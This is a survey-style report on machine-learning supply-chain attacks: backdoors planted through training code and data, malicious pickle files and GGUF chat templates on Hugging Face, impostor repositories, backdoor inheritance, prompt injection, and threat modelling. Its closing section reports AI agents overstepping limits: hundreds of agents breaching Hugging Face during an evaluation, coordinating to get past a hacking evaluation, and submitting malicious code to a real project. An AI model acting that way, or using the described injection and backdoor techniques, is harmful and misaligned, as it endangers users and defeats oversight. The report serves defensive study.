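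| Order of examples | The code or storage system that supplies examples | Training | No | Possibly, if it plants a backdoor |
| Runtime extension | An installed extension and one image in the dataset | Training | Only by finding that image | Possibly |
| Architecture | Model code that the victim copies | Use | No | No |
| Compiler | The compiler that the victim uses | Use | No | No |
| Random numbers | A package on the machine that generates images | Use | No | No |
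| Python functions | A package that the program imports | Use, in the published demonstrations | No | No |

Tests for backdoors may miss them because attackers can prepare for the tests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained backdoored models specifically to pass two kinds of test, and neither detected the backdoors. Rahaman and colleagues found that their extension made an obvious backdoor no harder to find in the finished model, but all three tests they tried missed a subtler one.

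Inspecting the data was even less useful against the runtime extension. Two filters detected 72–100% of poisoned images when these made up at least 2.5% of a dataset, but neither detected a poisoned image when it was the only one.

Inspecting the software is more promising. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that developers can reject architectures with a suspicious direct path from input to output. A reviewer could also spot the altered loss code, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three popular projects checked only the shape of the loss calculation's output, not its value.

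They suggest comparing the calculations in every training step with a list that an expert has approved, since the backdoor requires extra ones. This defense assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. Gao and colleagues point out that a malicious Python package could also overwrite the code that performs the check. They recommend searching every dependency's source code for attempts to modify other packages, which legitimate packages rarely do.

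Scanning for known malware is a weaker test. Five scanners did not flag Rahaman and colleagues' extension as malicious, but the researchers acknowledge that none had rules for this kind of attack. The result shows a gap in the rules, and scanners with suitable rules might still detect the extension.

In the experiments described here, researchers tampered with their own systems. Gao and colleagues mention a real case of sabotage at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with an AI project. They don't explain what the intern changed, and an insider may not have needed a malicious package to change it.

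## What are the risks of downloading a shared model?

A developer who downloads a model usually gets more than its parameters. The download also includes configuration files and sometimes code, and almost anyone can upload a model to a hub such as Hugging Face. Four things can go wrong:

- The model file may run malicious code as soon as a program loads it.
- The download may include separate code that the user has to agree to run.
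- The publisher may be an impostor.
- The files may be harmless as software, while the parameters contain a backdoor.

Safer file formats can stop a model file from running code when it loads, but they do little about impostors or backdoors.

### Why loading a file can run code

Python programs often save objects with a built-in tool called pickle, and PyTorch has long used it to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some import and call Python functions, because rebuilding a complicated object can require running code. An attacker can write a pickle file that calls a function to run a system command while the file is loading, before the model has processed any input. The rest of the file can still contain a working model.

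*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a crude example from March 2026. Someone uploaded what looked like a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model, but the repository contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days. When the researcher found it, some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no issue and the others had not finished.

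Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this danger by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, size and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading it copies the numbers into memory. PyTorch still uses pickle, but since version 2.6 it loads only arrays and a few simple types of data by default.

A safe weights file contains only numbers, so the user also needs code that defines the model's architecture. If that code comes from a well-known library, the user has to trust the library. Code from the model's publisher could be malicious even when the weights file is safe.

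### Testing the "safe" loaders

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a format can store a complete model, including its architecture, and still be safe to load. The paper reviews five popular machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs. The table gives its assessment of the main formats.

| How the model is saved | What the file contains | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
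|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle | Parameters and Python objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow's SavedModel | Parameters and calculations | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch's weights-only setting | Parameters | The loader restricts it, but the user needs architecture code from elsewhere |
| Keras with "safe mode" | Parameters and architecture | Yes, through three flaws, since fixed |
| Skops | Parameters and architecture | Yes, through three flaws, since fixed |
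| ONNX | Parameters and calculations from a limited set | Unlikely |

The researchers studied the source code of Keras and Skops because both advertised security for complete models. Skops saves models from scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Both tools describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker use a malicious file to run any code.

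The JSON files contained no code, but they named Python functions, which the loader looked up and called. In the first Keras flaw, an attacker could name a function for running system commands as if it were a layer of the model. Keras's developers responded by accepting only functions from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found a function inside Keras that could turn safe mode off. In the third flaw, if a user turned on safe mode and loaded a file in an older format, Keras ignored the setting without warning.

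Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar components before it loads them. Two of its flaws could make it call a different function from the one it had checked. In the third, a feature for writing a model's documentation switched to a pickle-based loader without warning if the file wasn't in the expected format.

The developers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, at first declined to fix the problem with older files. It told Digregorio and colleagues that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and said it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

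Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning of uploaded models. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a test attack for each one, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and never gave a final result for a fourth. It labelled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because the model used a feature that can contain code.

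The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised their average comfort with loading a stranger's model from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the share worried about malicious code fell from 83% to 15%. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0, even though it restricts the file's contents much more. A reassuring name seems to have influenced people more than the strength of the protection did. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so the exact figures may not apply to other users.

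### Code that the user agrees to run

The Transformers library includes code for many architectures, but a publisher with a new one may need to supply its own Python files. The model's configuration file specifies which of these files to use. Transformers runs them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The publisher's code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs, whatever format the weights are in.

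ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software security company JFrog into an attacker who tried three ways to run malicious code through a shared model. On November 24, 2026, a new account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The model's configuration file pointed to code that collected passwords and access tokens and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker also put this code in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template, a script that formats conversations for the model.

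Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. Those secrets showed that an AI agent was carrying out the attack. The agent used ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon had already found attackers using ARTEX agents to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

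Current versions of PyTorch would have blocked the pickles by default, and Transformers would have blocked the attempt through the chat template. Neither safeguard protects a user who has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a "model" with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

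### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A chat template combines the user's message with any standing instructions, in the format the model learned during training. The template can also add its own text, so anyone who edits it can insert instructions into every conversation without the user seeing them. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

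Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, warned about malicious GGUF templates in July 2025. It had reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Pillar says their responses left users responsible for checking the models they downloaded.

Sixteen months later, the security research group malspark found attackers using such templates. It scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and read 572,184 chat templates without running any of the models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

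One account had attached a Windows program to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a section that the software for running models never reads. The templates were clean until November 26, when the attacker changed them to make the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would extract and run the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

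The other account's three models had no program attached. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a fake instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might do so without asking the user.

黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27 and 2,807 times by November 29, when Hugging Face removed them. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far smaller, because loading the files was harmless in itself. The two models with the attached program accounted for 1,946 of the first 2,428 downloads, but anyone who downloaded them before November 26 got a template without the command. Everyone else was safe unless they pasted the command or had an agent that could run the script.

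Switching to safetensors would have kept the Windows program out of the weights file, since the format doesn't allow extra data at the end. It wouldn't have stopped the malicious instructions, because models in that format use chat templates too.

Other files that accompany a model can also change its answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* demonstrates this on fifteen models by altering a configuration file and the script that prepares prompts and processes the model's answers. The hidden change takes effect only if someone has also put a secret key on the machine, so this attack would be harder for an outsider to carry out than the ones malspark found.

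### How many alarms would be false?

Malicious models are rare enough that even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Suppose a scanner detects all five malicious models and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. It would raise about 157 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that were real would be:

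5 / (5 + 157) ≈ 3%

For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 31,000. At the original rate of one in 1,000, every additional 100,000 harmless models on the site would add 100 false alarms.

A security team could check 162 models by hand, so this scanner would be very useful to Hugging Face. It would be less useful as a warning label for the public, because users who found that 97% of the warnings were wrong would probably start to ignore them.

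Some real tools have false-alarm rates much higher than one in a thousand. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate above 20% for PickleBall, a tool that restricts what a pickle can do while it loads. The paper's own tool, RE-MOAT, runs a model and watches for actions that a model shouldn't need, such as unexpected network connections. It caught all 31 test attacks and raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. With a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 26,000, or about six false alarms among Splunk's 156,838 models.

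But despite its low false-alarm rate, RE-MOAT would probably have missed all five malicious GGUF models, because running them does nothing unusual to the computer. The harm begins only when a user or an agent acts on the model's answer.

### Who really published the model?

In May 2026, an impostor copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker reproduced the real model's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, this installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

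The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically generated names. That is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence about the downloads. The malicious program infected only Windows users who ran the script, so the download count does not measure the number of victims.

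Attackers can also claim a name before the real publisher uses it. The account that uploaded the two GGUF models with the attached program had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release. Someone searching for a new model the day it was announced might have found the impostor's page first.

Programs usually request a model by its account name and model name. If the owner gives up the account name and someone else registers it, a program that still uses the old address could download the new owner's files. Expired domains create the same problem for image datasets. Requesting one exact version of the files avoids this problem, if that version was safe.

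Even someone who downloads a model from a publisher's genuine account relies on the hub's security. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Publishers can sign their models to show that the files came from them, but a signature can't show whether the model behaves well.

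### How vulnerable models spread

People often fine-tune a shared model and publish the result, which others may fine-tune again. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as risky. They searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub and in the applications people run on Hugging Face. They also used the labels publishers add to show which model theirs came from.

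The names of 3,757 of the flagged models (22%) appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 GitHub projects. In the code they analysed, the researchers found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from. Some developers turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same command that loaded a flagged model.

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, far more than anyone has shown to be malicious. A flag does not mean that a model is malicious, and many flags indicate only that a file is in a format that could carry malicious code. The flagged model with the most mentions was made by Hugging Face to test its own software, and the one with the most derived models was an official release from Ultralytics.

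Developers had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and users had downloaded the new models 22,963 times. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the new models. One popular sentiment-analysis model had 24 descendants, only four of which had switched to safetensors. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the number of flagged descendants may be too low.

Few of the flags were inherited, though. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the others were probably flagged because of how their own publishers saved them.

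Malicious code and backdoors also spread differently. If a developer loads a malicious pickle, fine-tunes the model and saves it, the new file normally won't contain the malicious code, although the code may already have run on the developer's machine. A backdoor is in the model's parameters, so it can remain after fine-tuning and pass to the new file, even one saved as safetensors.

### Harmless files with a backdoor inside

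Gu and colleagues demonstrated this inheritance with a backdoored model for US street signs in their 2017 BadNets paper, the first widely known statement of the risk from backdoored models. They copied training images, added a trigger to the copies (a small yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower), and relabelled the stop signs among them. The resulting models misread more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger. When the researchers put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the model identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

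They then imitated a user who downloads the American model and retrains it to recognise Swedish signs. The user's training images were clean, but the trigger still reduced the new model's accuracy by an average of 25%. Retraining did not remove the backdoor, though it weakened the attacker's control, since the new model no longer reliably gave one chosen answer.

A malware scan would not detect a backdoored model saved as safetensors. Antivirus programs look for known malicious code, pickle scanners for dangerous functions, and template scanners for suspicious text, and the model contains none of these. It has the same number of parameters as a clean model, arranged in the same way, and only some of their values differ.

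Monitoring the model while it runs doesn't solve the problem either. Digregorio and colleagues designed RE-MOAT to detect attacks on the computer and explicitly excluded attacks on a model's predictions. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign reads the same files and performs the same calculations as one that labels it correctly.

Minnich and colleagues warned about poisoned checkpoints for coding agents. When such a model writes a malicious command, it is producing text, as it would for any other request. The agent software then runs the command, so a monitor that covers only the model would detect nothing unusual.

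Even a tester who happens to supply the trigger has to test the exact version that people will use. Researchers have trained language models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once compressed into the GGUF format, so a clean test of the original model would be little evidence that the compressed copy is safe.

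## How does the risk compare with attacks on deployed models?

Whether it is easier to attack a model during training or after its release depends largely on what the attacker can reach.

### What can outsiders reach?

In white-box evasion, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will do the most harm. An attacker without the parameters can use black-box evasion methods, such as submitting many inputs and learning from the model's answers, or training a similar model and hoping that an input crafted to fool it will also fool the real one.

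An experiment on Gmail shows how much it helps an attacker to have a model's parameters. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment, so it could send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time, and the files still worked. The researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though they also had to remove its file extension. When they crafted the changes on one retrained copy of Magika instead, changing ten bytes worked only 35% of the time. Training more copies closed much of the gap.

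*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often attackers have such access.

| Situation | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders could reach the training data and also submit inputs, as most backdoors require | 4.7% |
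| The company fine-tuned someone else's model | 48.1% |
| The conditions for white-box evasion were met | 4.1% |
| The conditions for black-box evasion were met | 34.6% |

On these figures, black-box evasion was possible about five times as often as direct tampering with training data. But the 6.6% counts only companies whose finished dataset was open to outsiders. Among participants who kept their dataset closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it first. Almost 89% of all participants used open-source code, and 48.1% fine-tuned existing models. Most of these companies therefore depended on outsiders, though an attacker didn't necessarily control the code or the models.

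The survey dates from 2023, and Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media, online groups and personal contacts. They didn't seek answers from people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so we can learn little about prompt injection from the results.

### How much data must an attacker control?

Grosse and colleagues also compared participants' answers with published attacks. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10–30%. Few participants took that share of their data from public sources, and most took either less or much more, so many published attacks assumed a victim unlike most participants.

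Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning less than 0.001% of a model's training text, far less than earlier experiments needed. These results largely answer the objection that poisoning a model trained on web text requires an unrealistic share of its data.

The later experiments don't settle what share of the training data an attacker needs for every kind of attack. They planted backdoors, while Grosse and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks that make a model less accurate in general. Clean data does little to counteract a backdoor, but an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean data and may still need to control a large share of the training set.

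Dataset size matters too. Many participants trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If an attacker added 250 poisoned examples to a set of 1,000, they would make up a fifth of the combined data, and someone might well notice.

### Cost, victims and persistence

The table compares two attacks on deployed models (evasion and prompt injection) with two on the pipeline.

| | Evasion | Prompt injection | Backdoor in the parameters | Malicious package |
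|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to submit inputs | A place to put text that the model will read | Influence over the data, training software or model file | Permission to publish, or a convincing name |
| Main cost | Queries, or training a similar model | Writing and testing the text | Planting the backdoor and waiting for people to use the model | Stealing a credential |
| Who is affected | Usually one system | Everyone whose assistant reads the text | Users of the model who meet the trigger | Everyone who installs the bad version |
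| How long it lasts | Until the developer changes the model | Until someone removes the text and any copy in the assistant's memory | As long as people use the model, unless later training removes it | Often hours, but stolen credentials work until someone cancels them |
| Chance of discovery | Varies, since a success can look like an ordinary mistake | Fairly good if someone keeps the text | Low until the trigger appears | High in the 2026 attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM |
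| Real attacks | Many crude tricks, little sign of gradients | At least one large theft and many crude attempts | None confirmed in a production language model | Repeated theft of credentials |

Money is not the main obstacle to either poisoning or prompt injection. Carlini and colleagues could have bought control of thousands of images in a popular dataset for $60 a year. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could steal customer data from a Salesforce AI agent after spending $5 on an expired domain that the agent still trusted.

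A bigger difference is how long the attacker waits for feedback. Someone attacking a chatbot can try a prompt, see the answer and improve the prompt within a minute, while someone poisoning web text has to wait for a developer to collect the text, train on it and release a model. If the trigger then fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether a filter removed the poisoned text or later training erased its effect.

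Prompt injection can reach as many people as some pipeline attacks. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned web page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. In 18 of the 33 attacks they list from 2024 onwards, the malicious instructions also persisted beyond one conversation, for example in the assistant's memory or in stored documents that it retrieved again.

Defenders can usually correct these problems without retraining the model, by deleting the text or clearing the memory. Evasion can require a new model, as it did when Google replaced Gmail's version of Magika. After the replacement, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google could replace the model because it ran the model itself. A publisher that discovers a backdoor in a model people have already downloaded can remove the file from its own page but can't replace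 the copies on other people's computers.

### Can ordinary system design handle the risk?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies shouldn't use robust models, which are trained to resist crafted inputs. These models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate on normal inputs.

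Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by z. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when:

z = A · p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

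The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is often realistic. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation gives:

z = rAp / (1 − p + rp)

When r is 10, the company could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points, over nine times as much as before. A bank that loses large sums to fraud might reasonably choose the robust model even though a photo-sorting service would not.

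Raff and colleagues recommend trying cheaper measures first. A company can require users to register with a payment card, add handwritten rules, retrain the model regularly so old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of its decisions. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering users in person and giving each person a cryptographic key, which would make fooling the face recognition much less useful.

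They are even less worried about poisoning, which they rate "unrealistic" or "impractical" depending on what the attacker knows. But those ratings depend on an attack probability close to zero, which they estimated by judgment rather than measured. They also say they found no real examples of poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge, but they had excluded attacks that people carried out without using algorithms, including the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

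Their main defence against poisoning is to sign each training example together with its label, so that any later change is detectable, and to return to an older dataset if something goes wrong. This would work well against an intruder who edits a company's labelled images, but less well for a language model trained on web pages. Like a hash, a signature can't reveal text that was already poisoned when the developer collected it, and web text has no separate label for a second person to check. Returning to an older dataset helps only if the developer discovers the poisoning and knows roughly when it began, and the developer then has to retrain the model.

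Raff and colleagues partly allow for this. They say their general advice doesn't apply to banks, governments or companies whose models other people build on, and they describe poisoning models through a supplier as a realistic threat. Almost half of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' study fine-tuned someone else's model. A company that does this can inherit a backdoor from a supplier that attackers are likely to target, even if the company itself is an unlikely target.

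For malicious packages, though, the sceptical argument is a reason to do more to secure the supply chain. Protecting credentials and build systems is ordinary security work that doesn't make a model less accurate.

### The case for putting deployed models first

The attackers in the package attacks described earlier mostly stole credentials and data, and no investigation found an altered model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the practical feasibility of tampering with a model's development to change its behaviour "has not been established", and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Hu and colleagues' later experiments make such tampering more plausible, but they didn't test whether an outsider could tamper with a leading developer's model.

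Prompt injection, by contrast, works on products that people already use, and anyone who can type into an application can try it. Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents, including attacks on ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Assistant. Most of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers, so they are better evidence that prompt injection works than that criminals often use it.

Criminals have used prompt injection in at least one substantial theft. In May 2026, someone used a Morse code message on X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000–$200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). AMBCrypto reports that the attacker returned an estimated 80–88% of the money under public pressure, though official statements had not fully confirmed this.

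Google looked for more attempts in the Common Crawl web archive. Many of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched for known phrases and couldn't see most social media, so it would have missed an attack like the one on Grok.

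A company that runs an AI agent on someone else's model therefore has good reason to deal with prompt injection before poisoned pretraining data. Its developers can limit what the agent is allowed to do, but they have little control over the data used to train the supplier's model. However, Google's security team regards indirect prompt injection as a continuing problem that nobody can solve once and for all (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

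Some supply-chain attacks may still deserve to rank as high as prompt injection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to attacks optimised against a model, because the former are cheaper and more reliable. On the record so far, malicious packages belong near the top of a company's list of risks, and backdoors in a model's parameters lower down.

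### How much do missing incidents prove?

A successful backdoor may never be counted as an incident. Even when the trigger appears and the model misbehaves, the victim may blame an ordinary error or a prompt injection.

Suppose attackers have planted N backdoors, and each has an independent chance d of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is:

(1 − d)ᴺ

If N is 50 and d is 1%, that chance is about 61%, so the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence against there being 50 backdoors. If d is 10%, the chance is only 0.5%, and the evidence would be strong. Nobody knows d, but it is probably higher for a backdoor that makes many agents run the same suspicious command than for one that activates only for a single target.

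The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from deployed high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow attack. A backdoor planted during pretraining could easily be more than six months old when someone first triggers it. Official vulnerability lists also miss many security problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of the security-related developer discussions they identified had an official vulnerability number, although many of those discussions probably concerned duplicate or minor problems.

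Backdoors may go undetected, which is a reason to look harder for them but not evidence that they are common. The same reasoning would apply to evasion attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, but an input that fools a fraud detector also goes unnoticed at first. A dormant backdoor is harder to discover because it causes no loss, whereas fraud eventually causes one that someone can trace to a transaction.

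### When one attack makes another work

An attacker can target both the training pipeline and the deployed model. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor requires poisoned training data and a trigger in something the agent later reads. In tests, the researchers placed the trigger in ordinary material such as a support ticket or the end of a log file. The poisoned models sometimes responded to it with the malicious command, while clean models never did.

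This attack differs from ordinary prompt injection because the text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would find only odd punctuation. But the attack rarely worked in a single run, so an attacker might do better with ordinary prompt injection, which requires no poisoning.

Poisoned training data can also make a model easier to jailbreak. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), an attacker who poisons the human preferences used in training can plant a phrase that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Ordinary jailbreakers have to search for wording that works, and developers often train models to resist the wording that jailbreakers find. An attacker who poisons the training data chooses the phrase in advance, and the developer has no reason to test it.

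Stealing a model's parameters makes evasion easier because the attacker can use white-box methods instead of black-box ones. Raff and colleagues describe a related case in which a facial-recognition company exposed its training data and code through a misconfigured web service. They conclude that robust models are most useful to companies that have already suffered such a breach.

An attack on a deployed model can also lead to a supply-chain attack. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which a prompt injection on GitHub made the coding assistant Copilot add malicious code to a software project. The change was subtle enough to pass human review. If an attacker did this to a library that AI developers use for training, the malicious code could compromise many other models.

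## What would a full threat model of the training pipeline include?

Most of the experiments described so far test one attacker with one kind of access. The BadNets attacker is a hired trainer, for example, and Carlini and colleagues' attacker buys expired domains. A developer has to plan for all such attackers at once, so a full threat model sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it, where they could get in, what they could change, who would suffer and how anyone would notice.

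### What needs protecting

| Asset | What an attacker might do | Who suffers | What might reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate | Users, and developers who build on the model | Strange answers, if anyone meets the trigger |
| Weights | Copy them or replace them | The developer, and users if the weights change | Unusual downloads or a changed hash |
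| Data | Read, edit or delete it | People whose details it contains, and users of the model | Access logs or an extortion demand |
| Credentials | Publish packages, enter other systems or run up bills | The owner and often other companies | An odd login or an unexpected bill |
| Evaluation results | Change the tests or scores, or leak the answers | Anyone who relies on the results | Good scores but poor performance in use |

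Evaluation results are the easiest of these to overlook. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a developer's release rules, such as which benchmarks a model must pass and with what score, are also configuration. Someone who lowers a passing score can get a bad model released without changing the model. The Olmo team chose between data mixtures partly by benchmark scores, so false scores could also have affected training.

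Training records need protection too. A programmer who loses the log of a software build can often run the build again, but training doesn't give exactly the same result twice. The log may therefore be the only reliable account of how a model was trained, and an intruder who edits it can hide what they changed.

Some attackers may only want the system to work badly. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, mention slowing a system down or flooding it with false alarms. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues, they say breaking into the computers is often a more practical way to do this than a mathematical attack on the model.

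Attacks are harder to notice than the last column of the table suggests, because AI systems tend to fail without obvious errors. A program with the wrong version of a dependency often crashes, while an altered model usually keeps giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a company whose assistant starts giving worse answers in the same two weeks that staff change its document search, safety filter and standing instructions. Unless the company has recorded which versions produced each answer, it can't easily tell which change was responsible, and a malicious change would add another possible cause.

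### Who might attack?

Vandals, such as the people who taught Tay to post abuse, want attention or amusement.

Criminals want money, so they have mostly taken credentials and data. A government can more easily wait until people use an altered model. ODNI wrote its 2022 guidance with foreign intelligence services in mind, and its list of possible aims includes disabling infrastructure that machine-learning systems manage.

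There is little public evidence that governments have altered models this way. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, says joint reporting has confirmed that attackers already poison training data. The guidance doesn't name the attackers or the victims.

A supplier may also be dishonest. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a widely used set of security standards for software supply chains, says that its controls can't directly stop a producer who deliberately publishes harmful code. Users have to decide whether to trust the producer, and might consider how many people read its code or what it would lose if caught. Having many readers is less reassuring for a model, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its parameters.

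Gao and colleagues mention an intern whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024 for interfering with an AI project. Scanning downloaded packages might not have stopped the intern, because insiders already have permission to use the system.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend dividing duties between people, requiring approvals and keeping audit logs to limit what an insider can do. The insider they describe can reach logs, prompts, stored data, model versions and deployment settings. A threat model for training should add the training code and the machines that run it. Approvals have limits. SLSA, for example, has no remedy for two trusted people who collude, or for a reviewer who approves changes without reading them.

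### AI agents as attackers

AI agents have attacked parts of the supply chain even when nobody told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the incident happened during a model evaluation. The research institute METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

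The agents got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says they reached five customer datasets that appeared related to benchmarks. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked its published packages and found them clean. Dubach notes that these findings don't show that the agents lacked permission to change anything.

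The agents had also entered other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered on July 28 that an agent it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

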